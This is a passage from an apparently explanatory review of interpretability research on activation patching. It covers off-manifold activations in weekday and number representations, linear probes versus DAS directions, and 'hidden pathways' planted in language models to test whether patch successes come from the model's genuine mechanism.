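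A model that is uncertain between Monday and Wednesday might also put its activation on the arc between them, at Tuesday's angle or elsewhere. But in the sentences Gupta and colleagues wrote about two possible days, the activations stayed near the angle of one day or the other, with a smaller radius when certainty was lower. Averaging these two groups would have given a point between the days, where hardly any single sentence's activation falls. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly, so the evidence is best for days two or three apart.

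Another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues fits this. They sorted weekday questions for Llama 3.1 70B by how many days the model had to add, up to 20. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the activations formed a stack of rings. Moving around a ring changed the day, and moving between rings changed the certainty. So both models seem to represent uncertainty along a separate direction.

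Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from ordinary web text, each ending in a weekday. They used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring and examined the activations of the rest in layer 28. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 times the radius apart, so many points fall between days, which at first seems to contradict their claim.

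Most of this scatter comes from the text before the final day in each excerpt. Replacing that day with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven activations removes any movement that the context causes equally for all seven days. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters.

The subtraction is reasonable, but it shows that a point's position in the plane isn't enough to tell whether the point is natural. Context can move a Tuesday activation to a position that would be halfway to Wednesday in another context. Whether the activation is off-manifold there depends on the other 4,094 dimensions, which is the remainder problem again.

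### Low sensitivity as a sign of natural activations

Gupta and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on finding suitable inputs. They cite earlier experiments in which natural activations tended to lie in stable regions, where a small change has little effect on later layers. At the boundaries between these regions, a small change has a large effect. If this holds generally, a researcher could test whether a patched activation looks natural by changing it slightly and measuring how much the later layers change.

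It isn't settled why natural activations should be stable. One possible explanation is that training rewards insensitivity to small, irrelevant differences between states that occur often, but provides no similar reward for states that never occur.

They measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a tiny change in each entry of the layer-2 activation on each entry of the layer-28 activation. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number. Around the ring, this number had seven minima, one at each day of the week. The next table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

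| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's dimensions | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large numbers are all in the top row. They confirm the staircase, but any network that sorts activations into seven days would respond more strongly near the border between two days, whether or not natural activations occur there. The random directions test naturalness better because they don't lead towards another day. Along them, the difference is 9% in Llama, 25% in Mistral and zero in GPT-2 XL, which modestly supports the idea that the arcs are unnatural.

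The model's vocabulary might also create the pattern, since English has names for the seven days but not for points between them. Gupta and colleagues checked this by removing the day names from the possible outputs. The overall effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks between days remained. Other words in the vocabulary showed the same sevenfold pattern, and they weren't unusually similar to the day names.

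If natural activations don't reach as far out as the low-sensitivity spokes, low sensitivity isn't a reliable sign that an activation is natural. A direction in the null space would be a simpler counterexample, since moving an activation along it has no effect on later layers, no matter how far the activation ends up from the data.

Gupta and colleagues say further work is needed to find out what causes stable regions and whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. They say these open questions limit how strongly their result supports seven separate states. They also accept that the high sensitivity between days could come from how the spline fills the gaps. They studied only weekdays, which are discrete, and suggest testing a continuous concept, such as colour.

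### What a fitted curve guarantees between its points

A spline passes through the average activations because its formula forces it to. Between them, its path depends on the method of fitting. Seven points on a circle of radius 1 don't determine the circle. A curve whose radius at angle θ is

r(θ) = 1 + 0.5 sin 7θ

also passes through all seven days, because sin 7θ is zero at every multiple of 360/7 degrees. But between the days it swings out to a radius of 1.5 and in to 0.5. We prefer the circle because it is smoother, and nothing in the seven averages tells us that the model does too.

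The output curve has the same limitation. For weekdays, it is interpolated between seven average outputs. A low energy halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday means that the steered output is close to a blend of the two averages, which the model may never produce. The leak to unrelated tokens doesn't depend on this blend, so it is stronger evidence against the straight path than the low energy is for the curved one.

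The guarantee improves when a concept has more values. A path from 36 to 91 on the ages curve passes through 54 other ages, each with its own average activation, while a path from Monday to Thursday passes through only two other days. This makes ages a better test of the curve than weekdays, even though the weekday outputs have much lower energy. With enough values, a researcher can leave some out, fit the curve to the rest, and check whether it predicts the missing activations, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their number helix. We could leave out Wednesday in the same way, but we couldn't check the curve between Tuesday and Wednesday because no day falls between them.

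The choice between a straight and a curved path doesn't affect a patch that fully replaces Monday with Thursday, because both endpoints are averages of natural activations. It matters when a researcher stops partway, sees an odd output, and concludes that the model doesn't use the day. The output may be odd because the patched activation is off-manifold, which is likely on a straight path and still possible on a fitted curve.

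## A running-maximum network where linear patches work

In November 2026, Hindupur, Fel and Ba described a small trained network in which linear patches move activations off the curve but still change the output largely as predicted. This network is the strongest case against treating every departure from a curve as a fault in the experiment.

The network reads 100 random numbers between 1 and 1,000 and outputs the largest so far after each one. For 3, 8, 5, the correct outputs are 3, 8, 8. A learned table gives each number a vector with 128 entries, called its embedding. One attention layer then compares the latest number, the query, with every number so far, including itself. The score for each pair is the dot product of their embeddings divided by √128. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the embeddings. A second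 learned table turns this average into a logit for each possible answer. In all four training runs, the network got more than 99.9% of the outputs right.

The same embedding therefore has to both make the largest number win the comparison and identify that number to the output layer.

The embeddings lie on a curve stretched along their first principal component, which accounts for 70% of their variance. The numbers fall in almost perfect order along this component, and the rest of the embedding curves through the other dimensions. Hindupur, Fel and Ba call the part along the first component the order component and the rest the readout component.

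### Why comparison and identity can separate

Let p be the order direction, with length 1. The embedding of a number i is then

E_i = a_i p + r_i

where a_i is its order coordinate and r_i is its readout component, at right angles to p. Suppose the query is q, the largest number so far is m, and k is a smaller number in the sequence. Before the division by √128, the score for m exceeds the score for k by

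E_q · E_m − E_q · E_k = a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q · (r_m − r_k)

The cross terms vanish because p is at right angles to every readout component. The first term on the right is the order term, and the second is the interference from the readout components. The order term decides which number gets the higher score if

a_q(a_m − a_k) > |r_q · (r_m − r_k)|

Here is a small example with three numbers.

| Number | Order coordinate | Readout component |
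|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 3 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 3 | 4 | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The dot product of two readout components is 1 if they belong to the same number and −0.5 otherwise. For the sequence 3, 1, the query is 1, and it must score 3 higher than itself. The order term is 2 × (4 − 2) = 4 and the interference is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so 3 scores higher by 2.5. For 2, 1, the order term is only 2, so 2 scores higher by 0.5. If the order coordinate of 2 were 2.5 instead of 3, the order term would be 1, and the interference would make the query score itself higher than 2.

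Copying the order coordinate of 3 into the first token of the sequence 1, 2 gives an embedding with order coordinate 4 and readout component (1, 0). None of the three numbers has this combination. When the query is 2, the patched token scores 3 × 4 − 0.5 = 11.5, while the query scores 9 + 1 = 10 against itself. The patched token has the higher score, but its readout component still identifies it as 1. If the output layer reads only that component, the network outputs 1 as the larger of 1 and 2.

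The order component couldn't do both jobs alone. If every embedding pointed along p and differed only in length, a longer embedding would multiply all the logits by the same factor, so the same answer would always have the highest logit. The embeddings therefore can't all lie on one ray, but they don't have to lie on a curve. Hindupur, Fel and Ba show that a straight line that misses the origin would also work, with embeddings (a_i, 1) and output vectors (2a_j, −a_j²). The logit for j is then a_i² − (a_i − a_j)², which is highest when j = i.

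On that straight line, swapping the first coordinate would turn one embedding completely into the other, transferring both order and identity. The extra structure in the trained network lets a patch change either order or identity without changing both.

### Patching one component at a time

The main experiment patched the second number in each sequence with a larger one. Suppose the second number is 400, the source is 900, and a later number is 600. An order patch should make the network keep outputting 400 after 600 appears, because the network compares the patched token as if it were 900. A readout patch, which replaces everything except the order component, should give 900 until 600 appears and 600 afterwards. A whole-vector patch should give 900 throughout.

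| Patch | Positions where order transfers | Positions where identity transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Order component | 40% | Under 1% |
| Readout component | Under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | Almost all | Almost all |

Order transfer is the share of answers that still come from the patched token when a later number is larger than the token's original value but smaller than the source's. Identity transfer is the share of answers that name the source when the original number would still be the largest.

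Both partial patches produce unnatural activations. The only natural activations at this site are the 1,000 embeddings in the table, and swapping one component between two different numbers gives a vector that isn't among them. The effects are still selective, and they were similar in all four training runs.

Patches along the second principal component or along random directions transferred neither order nor identity. This control is weaker than it seems because those patches moved the embedding much less, by 2.2 and 1.1 on average, compared with 12.5 for the order patch.

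### Why the order patch often fails

The patched token often gets the highest score without getting most of the weight. With two tokens in the sequence, a lead of 11 in the dot product gives the higher-scoring token only 73% of the weight, because the network divides the lead by √128. Reaching 97% takes a lead of about 39. The order term shrinks as two numbers get closer, so the network spreads attention more evenly between them and the layer outputs a mixture of their embeddings.

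The order coordinates are also slightly unreliable. The condition above holds for 99% of all combinations of query, maximum and smaller number, but for only 45% of those where the maximum and the smaller number are adjacent. Most of these failures occur because the first principal component puts the two numbers in the wrong order.

Ordinary inputs cause fewer problems because the output layer can often identify the larger number from a mixture. When the first of two numbers is larger by one, it gets the higher score only 3% of the time, but the network answers correctly 56% of the time. The output layer's ability to read mixtures probably works against the order patch, which gives the patched token a high order coordinate but leaves it with the readout component of a small number. When the patched token is mixed with an unpatched one, the output layer may then favour the unpatched token.

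The 40% figure also depends on how the researchers built the test. They set the source to 5 more than the largest number in a window of about 20 tokens. Once that largest number has appeared, the patched token competes for attention with a number only 5 below its new order value, and attention is soft at that gap.

A second experiment used gaps that occurred naturally. The researchers took a number that had just become the maximum, such as 700, and replaced it with a decoy 10 below the previous maximum, such as 490 when the previous maximum was 500. They then patched in the order component of 700. The network should now output the decoy, and it did in 87% of cases.

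That success would have counted as a failure if the researchers had expected the order direction to carry the whole number, because they would then have accepted only answers of 700 as correct. By the usual measure of how far a patch restores the logit of 700 relative to 500, the order patch recovered only 9% of the difference.

### A probe that points somewhere else

A linear probe predicted the number from the embedding with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the order direction. This is an angle of about 78 degrees, so patching along the probe's direction would have mostly missed the component that controls the comparison.

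Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a likely explanation. They studied ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty λ on large weights, which is also the kind that Hindupur, Fel and Ba used. For n samples, the probe's weight on each principal component is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Dividing by the variance favours low-variance directions. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1, and two components have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and correlations with the target of 0.98 and 0.1. Without a penalty, the weights are 9.8/100 = 0.098 and 0.01/0.01 = 1. The second component gets about ten times the weight of the first, although it explains only 1% of the target's variance and the first explains 96%. With a penalty of λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.097 and 0.0099, and the probe points almost exactly along the first component.

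Another measurement in the running-maximum network supports this explanation. The mean embedding of the larger 500 numbers minus the mean embedding of the smaller 500 has a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the order direction. This difference depends on how the embeddings vary with number size and involves no division by their variance.

Emneby and colleagues tested their account on Llama-2-7B, using people's birth years. The unpenalised probe's direction was 85 degrees from the one found by DAS, and patching along it left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as without a patch. When they chose the penalty based on the patch's effect, the angle fell to 26 degrees and the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for DAS. Testing a probe on held-out data may not reveal this problem. In a small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised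 one, but patching along it had almost no effect on the output.

Neuroscientists have a related problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives them weights of equal size, even though the second contains none of the brain signal.

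### Number comparison in a language model

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a similar separation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. They asked it to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The unpatched model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

The model's activations for the first number lie on a curve at layer 13, but DAS found a single direction there that controls the comparison. With (12, 61) as the base and (99, 61) as the source, patching this direction makes the model answer 12. The comparison comes out as if the first number were 99, but the model still outputs that number's value from the base prompt, much as the running-maximum network does after an order patch.

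The table shows how often the model gave this kind of answer, naming the patched number as it appears in the base prompt.

| Patch at layer 13 | First digit correct | Whole number correct |
|---|---|---|
| First number, one direction | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| First number, whole activation | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Second number, one direction | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Second number, whole activation | 98.0% | 11.5% |

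For the second number, the whole-vector patch does badly on whole numbers because it copies too much. Qwen processes numbers digit by digit, and the patch is at the last digit. With (71, 52) as the base and (71, 89) as the source, the whole-vector patch gives 59, combining the first digit of 52 with the last digit of 89, while the patch along one direction gives 52. So a linear patch can be cleaner than a whole-vector patch, even when the whole vector comes from a natural input.

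Comparing the two rows for the first number is less fair, because DAS trained that direction to produce the answer the test counts as correct. The direction for the second number avoids this problem because it is the top principal component. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues used that component because the direction DAS found for the second number partly encoded the result of the comparison instead of the number.

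They also found that an attention head in layer 14 then copies the first number's magnitude to the second number's position, where the two magnitudes lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Some neurons then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine these results into an overall answer. When they held 12 of the roughly 38,000 neurons in these two layers fixed, the patches became much less effective. This makes it less likely that the directions work only because of an accident of the DAS search.

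Earlier studies found similar results. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) reports that interventions in linear subspaces changed language models' answers to numerical comparisons more often than random directions did, although the advantage was smaller for latitudes. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) finds that magnitude and parity lie along separable linear directions. However, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues tested only one model in detail, and their patches show only that changing a direction is enough to change the answer, so the model may also have other ways to compare numbers.

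### What the later computation reads

Suppose a later step depends on an activation h only through its projection Qh. If a patched activation h' satisfies Qh' = Qh* for some natural activation h*, the step produces the same output for h' as for h*, even if h' is off-manifold.

In the running-maximum network, the comparison depends mostly on the order component, and the output layer depends mostly on the readout component. After an order patch, each receives a value that occurs naturally, even though no number's representation contains both values. In the seven-day circle, by contrast, one step uses both coordinates to compute the angle, so an unnatural pair often gives the wrong day.

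Other comparisons need more of the curve. To decide when to break a line, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to work out how close the current character count is to the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for one count to line it up with the curve for the other, so that the score is high when the difference falls within a certain range. A single direction is enough to find the larger number, but it can't produce a peak at a chosen difference, because for a fixed query the product of two coordinates keeps rising or falling as one of them grows. The dot product of two points on a curve can be highest when they line up, so paths that follow the curve make more sense for a computation like this.

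The running-maximum network's order direction also depends on how the network computes attention scores. Hindupur, Fel and Ba trained a version that based these scores on the distance between embeddings, so every query scored highest with itself. It still got 96.3% of outputs right, but it had no order direction, and its first principal component explained only 2.7% of the variance. Changing the output layer instead left the order direction in place, though they trained that version on less data.

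In the original network, the researchers fixed the matrices that usually transform embeddings before attention so that the embeddings passed through unchanged. An order direction can also arise when a network learns those matrices. Hindupur, Fel and Ba cite a similar "size direction" in small transformers that find the largest of a few numbers, studied in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

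The greater limitation is that the network has only one attention layer and no feed-forward neurons. A patched embedding affects the output only through dot products, softmax weights and averages, so there is no neuron for it to switch on that stays inactive for every natural embedding. Larger networks have many neurons that a patch might switch on.

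## Right answers through pathways that natural inputs never use

Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for a route through neurons that a patch activates but natural inputs leave inactive. Off-manifold activations are the most obvious way to trigger one, so it matters how often ordinary experiments produce them.

### How far common interventions stray

Grant and colleagues gave a proof about swapping coordinates and also measured three interventions in Llama language models. One adds a difference of means to change which entity the model links to which attribute. Another replaces an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction. The third is Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

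They compared the patched activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the least work needed to turn one set of points into the other if each set is treated as a pile of earth. For two sets of equal size, each natural activation is paired with one patched activation, and the EMD is the smallest average distance within pairs that any such pairing gives. If the natural points are at 0 and 10 on a line and the patched points are at 1 and 13, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 13, and the EMD is (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

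All three interventions exceeded the baseline distance between natural samples, although the shift and DAS change the model's answers very reliably.

The EMD compares whole sets of activations, so it can miss errors in individual patches. In the four-seasons example, the 12 swaps land on each season three times, so their EMD from the natural activations is zero, even though only 4 of them give the right season. The EMD also doesn't measure whether a difference affects the output.

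### When a difference does no harm

Suppose the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W. A displacement v in the null space of W has Wv = 0, so

W(h + v) = Wh

and nothing after this step changes, however large v is. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ. A displacement is in its behavioural null space if ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every activation h in a chosen set.

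Whether a displacement does harm also depends on the researcher's claim. If a neuron sums two inputs, adding 2 to one and subtracting 2 from the other leaves the sum unchanged. Such a displacement doesn't affect a claim about what the neuron computes, but it would mislead a researcher measuring how much each input contributes.

### A unit that fires only after a shift

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which a shift gives the right answer for the wrong reason. It takes an activation with four entries and has three hidden units, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero:

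u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the shift from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
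| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift turns both B activations into A, so its success rate is 100%, but it works through a hidden pathway for the first and an ordinary unit for the second. After the shift, the first activation gets its whole score from u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations. The second is also off the manifold, since no natural activation has 0.5 in any position, but its score comes from u₁, which the circuit uses for one of the natural A activations.

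### Projecting back onto the natural activations

A possible safeguard is to move each patched activation to the nearest point in the target class's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of that class's natural activations. In the circuit, the hull of class A is the line segment between its two activations, and both shifted points project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score there is 0, so the circuit no longer answers A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the shift worked only because it left the manifold.

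The projection doesn't support that conclusion, because the midpoint isn't a natural activation either. Both natural A activations have positive scores, and so does every point on the line between them except the midpoint, where the score is zero. If t runs from 0 to 1 along the line, the score is 0.25 − 0.5t up to the midpoint and t − 0.5 after it. The projection happens to move both shifted activations to the midpoint, the only point in the hull that the circuit doesn't assign to A. It also rejects the second shifted activation, which had succeeded through an ordinary unit.

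As with the straight midpoint between Monday and Thursday, an average of natural activations need not be natural. Moving each shifted activation to the nearest natural A activation would avoid this problem, but then the answer would always be A, whatever the shift had done. Checking which units are active, which Grant and colleagues also suggest, is more informative here.

### Side effects that appear in other contexts

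A hidden pathway can also change the network's behaviour in situations that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. The class with the highest score wins, and ties go to A:

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + c − 1

For the first shifted activation, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The answer is A when c is at most 0.75 and C when c is higher. On natural activations u₃ is zero, so C can't win unless c is greater than 1.25. An experiment that kept c below 0.75 would show a clean change from B to A but wouldn't reveal that the shift also lets C win at much lower values of c. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations are from natural ones and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

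Another of their examples needs no silent unit. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so these two entries cancel. With (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1). The output changes from 1 to −1, exactly the source's output, although h₃ and h₄, which determine the output on natural inputs, haven't changed. Each number in the patched activation is within its natural range, and only the combination is new. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the example shows why checking one unit at a time may not be enough.

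### Training patches to stay close

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem during the search for a subspace. For each patch, they averaged the natural activations that have the variable values the patched activation should have. They call this average the counterfactual latent vector, h_CL, and add a penalty to the usual DAS training:

½‖h' − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h', h_CL)

The penalty is lower when the patched activation is closer to the average and points in a similar direction. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on the penalty reduced the EMD without lowering interchange accuracy.

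In an artificial task with ten classes, one search was trained only on the network's answers and another only on a version of the penalty limited to the patched subspaces. The EMD was 0.032 for the first search and 0.007 for the second, although both had an interchange accuracy above 99%.

It helped more when they trained the search on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, the EMD in training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. This suggests that a smaller EMD improves accuracy, but the runs also differed in their training objective, which may explain the improvement instead.

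The penalty reduces harmless and harmful differences alike, and Grant and colleagues say that a hidden pathway may still be active when the difference is smaller. The penalty's target is also an average, so it has the same weakness as the convex hull. In the ReLU circuit, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit classifies as B. For a curved representation, averaging is risky if the researcher's hypothesis leaves out a variable that moves the activation around the curve. For example, the average over a full circle is its centre.

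### The dispute over dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, gives an earlier example of a hidden pathway. Its toy network maps a number x to the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero.

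With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, a linear patch along the direction (1, 1, 0) turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as predicted. But the third unit, which normally carries the number to the output, still holds 1. The output changed because the patch used variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

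Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something to an unnamed person, the model names Mary as the recipient. One signal it uses is whether the repeated name (here, John) came first or second. They used DAS to look for that signal in layer 8, both in the feed-forward block's neurons and in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs so far.

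| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The logit difference is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the incorrect one, so a fall of more than 100% means the incorrect name scores higher on average. Patching one direction in the feed-forward block cut the difference by almost half, while patching all the block's neurons slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its null-space part was removed, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. This fits the toy network, where the disconnected unit supplies the variation and the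 dormant one supplies the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because later layers get all their information from it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger is an author of both papers. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as finding nothing, because the logit difference can fall a long way without changing an answer. For example, if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. They also object that another experiment in the original paper trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. I think these are fair criticisms of the evidence that the effect is strong in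 real models, but they don't affect the toy network.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that the null-space test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change.

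However, this calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a linear patch requires, the output is 5 again. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the correct one, so neither version of the test identifies the correct direction in this network.

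Both sides agree that the geometry is common. Wu and colleagues call it a fact about distributed representations and reject the word "illusion". This seems reasonable if the claim is only that the direction can control the output. But the patch along (1, 1, 0) doesn't show how the toy network ordinarily produces its output, because the network does that through its third unit, which the patch doesn't change.

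*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures the disagreement by comparing each learned direction with an untrained whole-vector patch at the same site. To a first approximation, the effects of a patch's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest would push the output back. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. In unmodified language models, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than the whole-vector patch at most sites. It also changed the output at some sites where the whole-vector patch had no significant effect, mostly by small amounts and largely through attention.

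An excess alone doesn't show that there is a hidden pathway. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also has a larger effect than its whole-vector patch (140.7% versus 123.6%), although the other tests support that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison doesn't settle whether the extra effect is an illusion.

### Planting pathways in language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so it is hard to tell whether a method for detecting those patches works. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding their own hidden pathways. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

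One task was subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys near the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later feed-forward block and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes x beyond its usual range along u, the unit fires and changes the output.

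They planted four families of pathway:

- Silent pathways are new units that affect the output directly.
- Hijacked pathways add their signal to one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread it over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways on and then off. If it gave the predicted answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. In the ReLU circuit, with u₃ as the pathway, this rule would label the first shifted activation a wrong-mechanism success and the second a genuine success.

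DAS often found the planted pathways. When DAS was trained on gender prompts in models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of its successes. For agreement, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. High interchange accuracy in these models could therefore come mostly from a pathway that no benchmark prompt uses.

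In GPT-2, Liu and Chen reduced DAS's reliance on these pathways by penalising unusual activity in the later layers during training. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the three kinds of pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when they barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways.

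### Distance at the site and activity downstream

Liu and Chen then tested whether various measurements could pick out the wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each measurement by the chance that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The simplest measurement is the distance from the patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour. On the gender task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and pathways, which is worse than guessing. Successes through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. Grant and colleagues' local distance, which fits a flat space to nearby natural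 activations, scored almost the same.

Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the later layers instead. It records each neuron's range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile. It then repeats the patched run while holding every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears:

HPC = max(0, loss of logit difference) / typical natural logit difference

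In the ReLU circuit, u₃ is always 0 for natural A activations, so holding it at 0 reduces the first shifted activation's score from 0.5 to 0. The second activation keeps its score of 0.25 because u₁ is within its natural range. The test therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the convex-hull projection did not.

The next table gives the scores in the language models. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacked and distributed families, in which individual units leave their natural ranges.

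| Model | Task | Distance, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
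| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The scores of 0.82–1.00 for visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because holding each unit in its natural range switches off the planted units in a silent pathway, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined the correct label. They call these families a sanity check.

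In-range pathways are the harder test, and the score falls to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models because limiting each value to its natural range can leave an unusual combination unchanged. In the balanced layer, if 1 and 3 are both natural values for h₁ and h₂, this limit does not change the patched activation (1, 3, 1, 1). The last column of the table is for a version that first projects each later layer's activity onto a flat space fitted to nearby natural examples, which can detect some unusual combinations. This version helps in most of the larger models' cases but is no better than guessing for gender in Qwen2.5-7B.

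Small differences between the scores aren't reliable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, several scores changed by up to 0.21.

### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

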